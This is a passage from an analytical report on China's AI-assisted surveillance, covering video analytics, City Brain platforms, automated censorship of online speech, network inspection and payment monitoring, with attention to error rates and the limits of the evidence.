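Budgets are small so far. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour, or about 5,100 yuan ($760) per camera. The 12 tenders the newspaper reviewed had budgets of just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Even if each of China's roughly 3,000 counties and districts spent 10 million yuan, the total would be 30 billion yuan, a tenth of what analysts think the first generation cost. The low spending is consistent with adding software to existing networks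 rather than rebuilding them. It may also reflect a lack of money, since some local governments have delayed or missed payments on earlier contracts. One person familiar with Hikvision's business expected spending to rise fast.

Olcott's only evidence of results is a claim by industry executives that police in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, were already saving a lot of time. The claim is plausible for text search, but it doesn't show whether the software can predict anything.

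### Alarms for behaviour and crowds

The simplest behaviour alarms apply a rule to movement. Software detects a person, tracks their position from frame to frame and raises an alert if they stay within a few metres of a bridge railing for, say, two minutes. More complex alarms use a classifier trained on short clips of fights or falls. The newest systems let the operator ask a question. At Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, visitors asked a Hikvision camera what it was looking at and whether there was any safety risk, and it displayed its answers on a screen, according to 钛媒体's *海康，被AI改写* (2026). Nobody had to define "risk" first, which is convenient but means that nobody can say exactly what will set off the alarm.

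There are also public tests for this kind of software. In 2018 researchers at the University of Central Florida released 1,900 surveillance videos, some of which show events such as fights, robberies and road accidents. Their program gave a moment from such an event a higher score than an ordinary moment about 75 percent of the time, and later programs have come close to 90 percent. However, about half of the test videos contain such an event, while almost no footage from a real street would. Liyanage describes Huawei cameras that flag suspicious behaviour from a person's movements, but relies largely on company material.

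Suppose 20,000 people cross a bridge on foot each day, and once a month one of them is in danger of jumping. If the software wrongly flags one pedestrian in a thousand, it produces about 600 false alerts for each real one. That may be acceptable if a volunteer walks over and asks whether the person is all right, but hardly if police stop the person.

Crowds are easier, because the software mainly has to count. In 2016, researchers at ShanghaiTech University published a test using photographs of busy Shanghai streets, which show about 124 people on average. Their own program was off by about 26 people per photograph, and later programs were off by fewer than 10. Safety is also a strong reason to count crowds. Zheng recounts in *Happy Lunar New Year* that 36 people died in a crush on the Bund, Shanghai's riverfront, as crowds gathered to celebrate the start of 2015. Police in the surrounding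 district now watch crowd levels live and can disperse people or make them walk one way, according to Zhou's *Smart tech providing safer streets in Shanghai* (2021).

A crowd count can't distinguish 300 people queuing for a concert from 300 protesting over unpaid wages. Chen's *Across China, AI 'city brains' are changing how the government runs* lists monitoring illegal public assemblies among the uses of municipal platforms. In December 2025 the Fujian Police Academy went further with a patent for detecting "potential mass incidents", an official euphemism that covers protests and strikes as well as riots. According to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026), a model would combine data from cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn police as soon as an incident began to develop. If it missed one, the system would go back over the recordings to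 improve its detection. It is unclear whether police will ever use the patented system.

### Emotion and intent

At a police equipment expo in Beijing in June 2026, companies said their products could assess a suspect's mental state, risk level and even "core motivation". The most concrete product described in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) is a camera from Tiandy, a Tianjin company. It is meant to measure heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow in up to six people at once, after they stand in front of it for about ten seconds. Tiandy recommends it for the waiting areas of interrogation rooms.

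Each heartbeat slightly changes how much light the skin reflects, and software can detect the rhythm from video. Researchers have shown that this works for heart rate when people keep still in good light, but blood pressure is much harder to measure this way. Tiandy says its results are over 90 percent accurate but does not define accuracy in a way that would let anyone check. If it means that readings fall within 10 percent of the true value, a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg could appear as anything from 108 to 132, whereas the usual standard for medical devices allows an average error of only 5 mmHg.

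Even an accurate pulse reading would not reveal what someone is thinking, because innocent people's hearts also race before an interrogation. Tiandy's other suggested uses are more believable because they don't require inferring thoughts. The system could warn of a medical crisis, or flag an officer who breaks procedure by questioning a suspect alone.

Reading emotions from faces has a weaker basis. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a large review of the research. They found that people scowl more often when they are angry, but only around 30 percent of the time, and that people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Suppose that 2 percent of the people in a station are angry, and that 30 percent of them scowl, as do 5 percent of everyone else. If software detected every scowl perfectly and labelled it as anger, about 11 percent of the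 people it labelled would be angry.

Vendors of emotion-recognition software can report much higher accuracy because they usually test whether the software agrees with labels people gave to pictures, often of actors. This agreement does not establish what the person in the picture felt. Combining faces with voices and context might help, but vendors would need to test it on people whose feelings they had established in some other way.

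Claims about intent have even less support. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office examined a programme in which airport officers looked for passengers who showed signs of stress or deception. It cited reviews of more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better, or only slightly better, than chance. Software might notice signs that people miss, but no company at the Beijing expo is known to have published evidence that its product does.

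Police may act on such scores anyway. China Media Project reports that the Southwestern University of Political Science and Law, in Chongqing, devised a system for the places where petitioners meet officials. The system would warn police when microphones and cameras detect heightened emotion, and would treat petitioners as high risk if they had been without steady work for over a year or had not left home for seven days. Many petitioners are angry because officials have ignored them for years, so even a perfect anger detector would mostly flag people who pose no danger.

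### Pudong's City Brain

A City Brain is a municipal platform that gathers sensor and administrative data for city services and policing. The one in Pudong, a large district of Shanghai, opened in 2018 and tracks 150 "vital signs", such as emergency calls, visitor numbers in parks and breaches of waste disposal rules. Ryan and colleagues describe three layers, with the district centre at the top, town platforms below it, and "micro-platforms" for communities and villages at the bottom.

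The system's size depends on what one counts. The Pudong New Area government (2019) counted about 40,000 linked sensing devices and 341 connected working systems, including those of the police. Two years later, the German broadcaster ARD reported 290,000 cameras.

| Year | Number | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 40,000 | Sensing devices linked to the district centre | Pudong New Area government |
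| 2019 | Over 8,000 | Video channels that the centre shares with police | Shanghai media, in Ryan and colleagues |
| 2021 | At least 290,000 | Cameras connected to the system | ARD, in Ryan and colleagues |
| 2023 | 2,300 | Video sources in one town, Zhangjiang | Tender, in Ryan and colleagues |

The system may have grown very fast between 2019 and 2021, or the later figure may include cameras that the centre can access but does not routinely analyse. The police also have their own network. In 2025 the Pudong branch of the Shanghai Public Security Bureau sought a contractor to maintain video equipment across 65 police stations for a year.

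The platform routinely monitors construction trucks. Two government departments upload the locations of building sites and the trucks' destinations. Roadside cameras pick out the trucks from other traffic, and if one speeds or leaves waste in the open, police and city officials learn of it within minutes, according to SHINE's *Pudong's futuristic 'City Brain' can foresee the future*. The recognition task is easy, and the platform is useful because it gives several departments the same information.

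Zhangjiang's plans were more ambitious. In 2023 the town wanted a platform that would "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms" and could pass these alarms up to the district. Baidu won the contract to build it. The tender did not specify what kind of gathering should trigger an alarm. The town also wanted software to detect illegal parking, street vending and similar offences in camera and drone footage and to enforce the rules automatically. Ryan and colleagues could not establish what automatic enforcement means in practice. It might only mean sending an electronic fine to the owner of an illegally parked car.

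Surveillance systems have also expanded from one purpose to another. Li reports in *Kangqiao takes 'smart' approach to virus containment* that during the pandemic the Pudong town of Kangqiao added tools to track people from infected areas and detect large gatherings. The same tools would work just as well on gatherings unrelated to the virus.

There is little evidence that the centre can predict problems. Its deputy head told SHINE in 2022 that he hoped to discover problems before residents complained, and that the centre was considering performance targets for this, so it apparently had no such targets four years after its launch. During that spring's lockdown, Pudong residents made 387,195 pandemic-related inquiries to the city helpline, many of them about food and medical supplies.

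### Drones and robots

Drones give these systems a view of places without fixed cameras. Police in Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, reported in 2024 that they had more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres, and called the result an "all-encompassing, and all-time safety net", in Ryan and colleagues' translation. That is about one drone per 7.5 square kilometres, across somewhat more than a fifth of the municipality. Small drones usually have to land after less than an hour, so "all-time" is surely an exaggeration. Drones are probably most useful once police know where to send them.

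Ground robots are at an earlier stage. In Wuxi, near Shanghai, they tell riders to put on helmets. Police plan to have them patrol residential areas on their own while officers follow the view through augmented reality glasses. These details come from *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. The article gives no error rates.

### Language models in the command centre

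Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain had adopted R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released weeks earlier. Many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, gave more detail than most, saying that their platform could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" to help decide where to send officers.

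R1 can process text but not video, so other software must first turn the footage into records, such as a plate number with a time and a place. The language model can then translate an officer's question into a database search and summarise the results. This makes existing data much easier to use, but it adds a source of error, because the model may connect two records when neither supports the connection. In late 2025, Ryan and colleagues judged that generative AI in City Brains was still at a fairly early stage. The announcements are weak evidence of use, because officials and vendors gain from appearing advanced.

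*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND report by Mei and Rinaldi (2026), suggests why the party wants these tools so much. Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but has not unified the bureaucracy that carries it out, and the report calls AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". A language model can read reports from offices whose databases were never designed to connect. It cannot supply information those offices failed to record, and a fluent summary may hide the gap from the official who reads it.

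## How online speech is monitored and censored

China controls online speech in three ways. Platforms remove posts or hide them from most users. Analysts measure opinion by tracking what people are discussing and how angry they are about it. Police identify the people who wrote particular posts. All three activities rely on classifiers and embeddings, and sometimes on the same companies' products, but each can happen without the others. For example, a complaint about a hospital may stay online for months while the county government pays a company to count such complaints. Someone whose post disappears within seconds may never hear from the police, although real-name registration would make them easy to find.

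### From upload to penalty

Suppose a factory worker whose employer owes her two months' wages uploads a photograph of a handwritten sign outside the factory. The sign reads "Everyone at the gate, 8 tomorrow", and her caption is "Nice weather for a walk".

Platforms usually first check a post against a list of banned words. They apply such lists to captions, text extracted from images and audio transcripts, according to Ryan and colleagues. Her caption contains nothing suspicious, and the sign may pass too, because a platform can hardly ban the word "gate". Software can also compare the photograph with banned images, but this one is new.

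Classifiers then score the post. A model that relates pictures to text can give a high score to the combination of a factory, a sign and a time of day, even if each is harmless alone. The search company Baidu sells the Content Censoring Platform, which scores text, images, audio, video and live streams, and uses thresholds to block an item, slow its spread or send it to a human reviewer. To use invented numbers, a platform might block anything above 0.95, hold anything from 0.6 to 0.95 for review and limit the reach of anything from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.7, the worker's post goes into the review queue.

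At 0.5 it would have appeared on her own page but not in recommended feeds, and perhaps not in search results. She could not easily have told whether it was being restricted or people just weren't interested. Platforms also have to promote approved material. Since March 2022 a regulation has required recommendation algorithms to "adhere to mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", which typically means praise for party policies and national achievements.

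A reviewer now opens the post, sees a call to gather and deletes it. Baidu's software for reviewers sorts the queue by risk, records each decision with the rule applied, and uses the decisions to retrain the classifiers. The platform may also punish the account. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and its moderation system gives users risk scores based on their behaviour and imposes heavier penalties for repeated or serious violations. In Tencent's workplace products, the system can check nicknames, internal announcements and group chat messages.

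The platform may also report the user to the police. Baidu says it has cooperated with police in more than 100 criminal cases. Its tools for this focus on fraud and cybercrime, so the figure is evidence that Baidu works with police, but not of how often it does so in political cases. In a 2021 study of which users platforms report to the government, the political scientists Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller found that who the user was often mattered more than what they wrote. A worker with 40 followers may well face no consequence beyond having her post deleted.

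Ryan and colleagues rely largely on the companies' own descriptions of these products, which say little about how often the software is right.

### Why platforms automate

Suppose that users of a large platform publish 100 million posts a day and that a reviewer can check 2,000 in an eight-hour shift, or one every 14 seconds. Checking every post would take 50,000 reviewers a day. If software clears 99 percent of the posts, 500 reviewers can check the rest. At 4,500 yuan a month each, and ignoring days off, the wage bill falls from 225 million yuan a month to 2.25 million.

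Most of the posts in that queue would probably be harmless. Suppose that 100,000 of the day's posts break the rules, and that the software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.9 percent of the rest. Reviewers would then receive about 90,000 correct alerts and 900,000 false ones, and 10,000 forbidden posts would stay online. The platform could save even the 500 salaries by deleting everything the software flags, but it would then delete 900,000 harmless posts a day. Platforms have some reason to delete too much, since the regulator can punish them for missing a political post, while wrongly deleting a post mostly annoys its author.

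Automation on this scale is fairly recent. In *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*, King (2014) described censorship as manual work done by about 200,000 people in government and social media companies. Smaller companies have the same legal duty to censor but often cannot afford to build their own software, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, can now sell them theirs. Ryan and colleagues argue that this legal duty has created a market that makes censorship cheaper every year.

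Companies must also control what their own chatbots write. Under a national standard from 2025, developers must reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of its material is "illegal or undesirable," and must test each model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

### What machines still miss

The best public evidence on the limits of automated censorship comes from job advertisements for human content reviewers. Ryan and colleagues examined a sample of 100 from 2025. Employers asked for "political acumen", a strong sense of what is newsworthy and the ability to spot topics that are about to become popular online. Most jobs required little more than a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills, and the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). Advertisements for managers offered 10,000 to 20,000 yuan and put more emphasis on databases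 and system design.

Many advertisements also asked reviewers to help improve the software by reporting posts it missed, posts it wrongly flagged, and new slang. In an interview with CIVICUS, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Fergus Ryan gave the familiar example of people using "Winnie the Pooh" as code for Xi Jinping. A classifier trained before a nickname appears has no examples of its political meaning. Once reviewers have labelled a few hundred posts, the nickname no longer evades the classifier, and people invent another.

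The Human Rights Foundation, a New York organisation that campaigns against authoritarian governments, funded the study. This may have influenced the choice of topics and the tone, but it is unlikely to have affected what Chinese employers wrote in their advertisements. A bigger limitation is that a hundred advertisements cannot show how many reviewers work in China or whether the number is falling. The study covers 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then. They can often infer what an unfamiliar nickname means from the rest of the conversation, so the need for reviewers has probably shrunk, though a person would still have to specify any overnight change in what is politically forbidden.

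### Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian and Korean

Chinese-language filters are of little use on a livestream in Tibetan. By official figures, China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans, and not all of them use their group's language. The markets for these languages are too small for companies to build good models, so the state is paying for the models.

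In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a National Key Laboratory of Ethnic Language Intelligent Analysis and Security Governance at Minzu University in Beijing. Ryan and colleagues found that the laboratory develops LLMs in all four languages and aims to use them in a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". The platform would analyse text, pictures, emoticons and video, follow topics as they spread, assess public sentiment and issue warnings.

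One way to monitor posts in several languages is to train a single model on all of them, so that a Tibetan sentence and its Chinese translation get similar embeddings. A classifier trained on labelled Chinese posts then works to some extent on Tibetan ones, which saves most of the labelling. It tends to work worse for languages with little training text, and speech in different dialects is harder still.

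The laboratory's website is good evidence of its aims, but it doesn't show that police or platforms use the models, or that the models work well. In September 2025 the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, looked for a contractor to move a Tibetan LLM to new servers, so at least one such model was already in use or close to it. Companies were still advertising for reviewers who could read Tibetan and Uyghur, which suggests that software could not do the job alone.

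Police already arrest people for online speech without better AI models. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China notes that police arrested 97 Tibetans in 2025 for livestreaming and posting videos in Tibetan on Douyin and other platforms. Investigators set up 27 special task forces for this. It is unclear how they found the videos, and tips from other users could explain many of the cases.

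### Which posts disappear

Three US-based political scientists, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, produced the classic research on what Chinese censors delete. Their first study, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), covered nearly 1,400 social media services. Their software downloaded posts soon after publication, before censors could reach most of them, and later checked which had disappeared. The team analysed more than 11 million posts, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

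One study of Chinese censorship found that censors often left harsh criticism of leaders alone but deleted posts about events that might bring crowds together. Whether such a post supported or opposed the government made little difference. However, the study could not establish that the potential to draw crowds caused the deletions, because posts about protests differ from other posts in many ways. Its software also could not detect posts that platforms had blocked before publication.

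In an experiment reported in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) had their own team write posts and tracked what happened to them. Assistants in China and the United States opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 different posts, according to a summary of the same title by PDEL, a research laboratory at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers randomly assigned types of post to accounts. Some posts discussed current events involving collective action and others did not, and within each group some supported the government and some opposed it. The team then checked from computers around the world which posts appeared and which stayed up.

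Because assignment was random, differences between the accounts could not explain the result. The sample was also large enough to detect fairly small effects. If half of 1,200 independent posts concern collective action, chance alone will rarely make the removal rates of the two halves differ by more than about six percentage points. The experiment confirmed the earlier finding. As King put it, criticism of the state and its leaders is "routinely published", whereas posts with the potential to start collective action are much more likely to be removed.

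The team also set up its own social media site in China and hired Chinese firms to supply the same censorship tools that other sites used. The team could then see the available settings and ask the suppliers' support staff how to use them.

Later work has narrowed the conclusion. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts it with Tai's (2014) research on censorship directives, which found that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy, whether or not the news might lead people to gather. In 2019 Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued that much of the criticism that escaped censorship in the 2013 data concerned policies on which the government had invited comments, and that uninvited criticism was more likely to be censored. These findings are partly compatible, because directives to news media and decisions about individual posts may follow different rules.

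The experiments also describe the internet of the early 2010s. HRIC's list of heavily censored topics for April 2026, taken from an archive of deleted material, includes coverage of a fatal knife attack in Shenyang and mockery of the Ministry of State Security, which had blamed foreign organisations for young people's reluctance to work hard. Neither topic involved a call to gather. Because the archive collects notable deletions rather than a random sample, it cannot show how an ordinary critical post's chance of deletion has changed. It does show that "criticism is allowed" would be a poor summary of the rules today.

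### Measuring opinion

Public-opinion monitoring in China grew out of a scandal in June 2007, when internet users learned that a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province had held more than 400 migrant workers, including children, in conditions close to slavery. Parents searching for their missing children had exposed it, and anger spread faster than officials could contain it. By 2008, state media, universities and private companies were selling reports on online opinion, according to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025). Local governments made up 57 percent of the clients in 2013.

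A monitoring dashboard collects posts and news articles, groups those with similar embeddings into topics, and counts them. One simple way to detect unusual activity is to calculate

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is the number of posts in the last hour, *μ* the usual number and *σ* the standard deviation, which measures how much the number normally varies. If a county hospital usually gets 40 mentions an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, then 90 mentions give a *z* of 5. A classifier also estimates how many posts are angry, and the dashboard lists the accounts that are spreading the topic most.

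The alert threshold also affects the number of false alarms. A system that checks 10,000 topics every hour makes 240,000 checks a day. If the counts followed a normal distribution, an alert set at *z* = 3 would go off about 320 times a day by chance. Online discussion is more erratic, so the real number would be higher.

Eefung, a company in Changsha, sells a typical range of these products. One tracks news sites, another gives early warnings about social networks, and a third, Eefung claims, helps analysts write reports more than ten times faster. The company has not published evidence for this, but it is believable for routine reports, which mostly repeat counts and quote posts.

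LLMs improve several parts of this work. They can recognise that a joke about a "tortoise on a utility pole" concerns Xi Jinping, if the surrounding posts make it clear. They can also condense thousands of comments into a page that an official will read, though the summary may exaggerate a view that only a few people expressed. The case for forecasts is much weaker, because if a platform deletes a topic that a model predicted would spread widely, nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. A company could test its forecasts by leaving some flagged topics alone, but few officials would agree to that.

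A leaked dataset gives a rare look at an LLM doing this work. Marc Hofer of NetAskari found it on an unsecured server with links to Baidu. The 300-gigabyte dataset contains 133,000 items, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Most of the material that China Media Project examined consisted of articles from 2024, each with the same instruction for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and put the article into one of 38 categories for public-opinion monitoring.

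Most categories are mundane, such as culture and sport. Military matters, social developments and current affairs have the highest priority. Social developments include emergencies, social problems and people's grievances about their livelihoods. Taiwan's political situation is the only specific example in the list. The material included advice for families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge. It also included state media reports, because the instruction is to classify articles by topic, regardless of whether they are false or hostile.

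When China Media Project gave Baidu's chatbot the instruction and an article, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software can read. This shows that such a system takes little effort. One person labeling 2,000 items a day would need about 67 working days to finish the 133,000 items.

The dataset is weaker evidence of censorship than some of the coverage implied. China Media Project could not confirm whether Baidu owned it or whether a regulator had ordered these categories. The instruction covers sorting articles but not deleting them. The labels might go straight to a monitoring service or help train a smaller and cheaper classifier.

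### What users asked ChatGPT for

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but some people there use it through a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country. The company has repeatedly banned the accounts of users who wanted help with surveillance work.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT users who wrote sales pitches for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The product was supposed to read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other foreign platforms, look for calls to join protests about human rights in China, and pass the findings to Chinese authorities. One user also asked ChatGPT to fix the program's code, which most often listed a small version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, as the source of the analysis. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed the program.

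OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) adds two cases from that autumn. One user wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan foreign platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" people connected to Uyghurs. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. Other accounts, probably also from China, were still asking for help designing monitoring systems in 2026, according to OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026).

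According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. By the user's account, 300 people in one province worked on these operations and had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. The status reports described using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation. They also mentioned that a young woman in China was arrested and interrogated on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, so using a foreign platform does not guarantee anonymity.

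OpenAI matched some of the user's claims to public traces, such as a fake obituary for a living dissident, but could not verify the number of staff or the use of the Chinese models. The user also had an obvious reason to impress superiors. OpenAI has an interest too, since it competes with the developers of those models and has urged the US government to support "democratic AI". Its cases also come from an unusual group, people careless enough to use an American company's chatbot for Chinese security work. Once police run a model on their own servers, no outside company can monitor their use of it or ban them.

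### Inspection on the network

The Great Firewall works on internet connections, mostly those between China and the rest of the world, whereas platforms can only control what people do on their own services. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) lists the firewall's main methods. It can block a server's numerical address, or send a false reply when a browser looks up that address. Even an encrypted connection usually begins with the website's name in readable form, and the firewall can cut the connection when it detects a banned name. To find VPNs and similar tools, it looks for telltale patterns in encrypted traffic and contacts suspicious servers to see how they respond.

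Much of what outsiders know about the newest equipment comes from files leaked from Geedge Networks and MESA Lab, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that works with Geedge. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reports that the files became public on 11 September 2025 and total about 600 gigabytes. A single archive of software packages takes up about 500 gigabytes, so the number of internal documents, more than 100,000, is a better measure of what the files reveal. Reporters and researchers had spent most of a year reading the files before their public release.

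Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway. Telecom operators install it in their networks, where it can scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. It uses deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of data packets as well as their addresses. Normal encryption still hides the contents of messages, but the gateway can record which service a phone connected to, when, for how long and how much data it sent, and the phone company knows whose phone it is. The leaked source code is complete enough for outsiders to build and run a copy of the gateway, which shows that it is a working product.

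The company sells the system to foreign governments and supplies Chinese provinces. HRIC's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* describes separate provincial censorship systems in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. The Jiangsu project was for detecting online scams, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), and little information about Fujian has emerged. Both accounts may be right, because the same gateway can block a fraudulent investment site or a news site, depending on the rules its operator loads. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the leak, found that clients can set different rules for different regions.

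The Xinjiang project, which began in 2022, goes furthest towards identifying individuals. A program called Cyber Narrator can monitor people even if they post nothing. It draws a graph of a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and the websites they visit. It can send an alert when a particular person enters an area, changes a SIM card, makes an international call or uses a foreign social media app. It can also map where the members of a monitored group are and look for unusual gatherings.

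Stopping people from getting around the firewall was also a priority there. Minutes of a 2024 meeting, quoted by The Globe and Mail, describe it as a "long-term struggle and technical confrontation". But VPN use is a crude sign of political intent, since students, traders and gamers also use VPNs and probably far outnumber activists.

Geedge is developing software that would combine internet activity, location data and phone records to estimate a person's "political risk" before they take any public action. HRIC reports this, citing documents that Vanderbilt University uncovered in 2026. No test of the software's accuracy is public.

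## How financial data is collected and analysed

Payment records can reveal things people never post online, such as which clinic they visit and which causes they support. China's banks and payment companies keep these records to settle bills and to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. Police can demand the records in a criminal case. It is much less clear how often they get them in other ways.

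### The path of one payment

Suppose a teacher buys a book for 40 yuan by scanning a shop's QR code with Alipay, Ant Group's payment app, which takes the money from her bank account. Alipay had to verify her identity before she could use the app freely. Under rules from 2016, a user whom the company has checked against one outside database can spend only 1,000 yuan in total from an Alipay balance, while a user checked against five can spend 200,000 yuan a year. WeChat Pay, which Tencent runs through its subsidiary Tenpay, follows the same rules.

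When a teacher pays 40 yuan from her bank account through Alipay, Alipay sends the payment order to NetsUnion, a clearing house partly owned by bodies under the central bank. NetsUnion passes the order to her bank, which takes the money from her account. Since mid-2018, payment companies have had to route every online payment that involves a bank account this way. Before that, Alipay dealt with banks directly, and a bank might see only that its customer had paid "Alipay".

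| Who | What they normally hold | How the state can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Alipay or WeChat Pay | Identity, phone, linked cards, device, often location, shop, amount and time | Reports to the central bank; central bank investigations; police demands |
| NetsUnion | Both accounts, shop, amount and time | Central bank supervision; police demands |
| Bank | Identity, balance, salary and transfers | As for Alipay, plus checks by the tax office |
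| Shop or shopping platform | What the customer bought | Police demands; platforms also report sellers' income to the tax office |

A transfer between two Alipay balances doesn't involve a bank account, so it can stay on the company's own books.

The tax office has narrower powers than the police. The head of a county tax bureau can approve a check of a business's bank accounts, but checking the personal savings of a suspect in a tax case requires approval at city level. Since October 2025, online platforms have also had to report sellers' identities and incomes to the tax office every quarter, though these reports don't show what each customer bought.

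Police can query and freeze a suspect's accounts under the Criminal Procedure Law without asking a court. An anti-fraud law in force since December 2022 provides for a system that lets them query, stop and freeze payments immediately. The law also allows banks and payment companies to collect the network addresses and device locations of customers whose accounts behave unusually.

*Cashless Society, Cached Data* (2017), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, called the extent of Alipay's data sharing with the government "troublingly unclear". That is still a fair description, since neither Alipay nor WeChat Pay is known to publish how many requests it receives from Chinese authorities.

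### What banks and payment companies must report

Institutions send two kinds of report to the central bank's Anti-Money Laundering Monitoring and Analysis Center. One kind, the large-transaction report, is required when transactions reach a fixed threshold: 50,000 yuan in cash in a day, 500,000 yuan in domestic transfers by an individual, 200,000 yuan sent or received across the border by an individual, or 2 million yuan in transfers by a company. These reports don't imply wrongdoing.

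Suspicious-transaction reports have no minimum amount. A bank must file one if it has reason to suspect a link to money laundering or terrorist financing, within five working days of reaching that conclusion, according to Lexology's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), a legal guide with a China chapter by the law firm Han Kun. The centre can ask for more information but has no law enforcement powers. If the central bank finds signs of a crime, it can refer the case to the police.

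The amended Anti-Money Laundering Law, in force since January 2025, widened this system. It added "other crimes" to the seven types of underlying crime listed in the old law. Institutions must now keep customer and transaction records for at least ten years instead of five. Since February 2026, everyone in China, not only banks, has had to check clients and counterparties against official blacklists, including one kept by the national counter-terrorism body. Nobody may provide money or services to those listed.

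Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Money Laundering Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) also limits how officials may use the data. Regulators may use it only for anti-money-laundering work, and judicial authorities only for related criminal proceedings. If officials followed this strictly, they could not search the reports for dissidents. But Article 3 requires anti-money-laundering work to follow party policy and the "overall national security outlook", and the police and the Ministry of State Security both belong to the conference that coordinates that work. Police can also get the same records from a bank under the Criminal Procedure Law, in which case Article 7 may not apply.

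Institutions have good reason to report too much, because an unnecessary report costs them very little compared with a fine. The central bank's anti-money-laundering fines on payment companies rose from 41 million yuan in 2021 to 2.2 billion in 2023, according to the IMF's *Technical Note on Anti-Money Laundering/Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2025). In September 2026 the central bank fined four banks and their executives more than 50 million yuan for various breaches, according to Yicai's *China's Central Bank Fines Four Lenders for Anti-Money Laundering, Data Security Breaches* (2026). One of the banks paid over 17 million yuan for breaches that involved less than 300 yuan in illegal proceeds.

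### From fixed rules to graphs

The simplest monitoring software applies rules, such as one that raises an alert if a customer deposits just under 50,000 yuan in cash five days in a row. Rules are easy to explain to an inspector, but criminals can learn them.

Anomaly scores don't need a rule for each trick. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly picks a feature at random, such as the number of people paying into an account, and splits a sample of accounts at a random value. An unusual account ends up alone after few splits. Its score is

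*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the account and *c* is the average expected for a sample of that size. With 256 accounts, *c* is about 10. An account that is alone after 4 splits scores about 0.76, while an ordinary one scores about 0.5. But someone who has just sold a flat is also unusual, so a high score is only a reason to look.

Graph methods treat accounts as points and transfers as arrows between them. They can find patterns that no single transfer reveals, such as many small payments into one account. But very different people can produce the same pattern.

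| | Fraud ring | Charity appeal | Legal-defence fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in | 300 people send 200 yuan each in two days | The same | The same |
| What they think they are paying for | A deposit for a job that doesn't exist | A child's operation | Lawyers for detained workers |
| Money out | To five new accounts within an hour | To a hospital within a week | To two law firms and several families within a week |
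| Explanation for the bank | A false one | A hospital bill | One the organisers may be afraid to give |

Each account receives 60,000 yuan, far below the threshold for a large-transaction report on transfers. A rule that flags accounts receiving many small payments would flag all three. Suppose that 10,000 accounts in a province match the rule in a month, and that 300 of them belong to fraud rings. Only 3 percent of the alerts would be correct. If the rule also required the money to leave within an hour, it might still flag 270 of the fraud accounts but only 500 of the others, making 35 percent of the alerts correct. The added condition would usually clear the charity and the legal-defence fund.

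People who raise money for detained activists may not stay clear of suspicion for long. If they fear that police will freeze the fund, they have a reason to move the money quickly, and their transfers then look like those of a fraud ring. Chinese charity law also allows only approved organisations to raise money from the public for other people's benefit. A fund for detained activists is very unlikely to get approval, so it lacks the paperwork that would reassure a bank.

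Software can also spread suspicion from one account to its neighbours. A simple version gives account *i* the score

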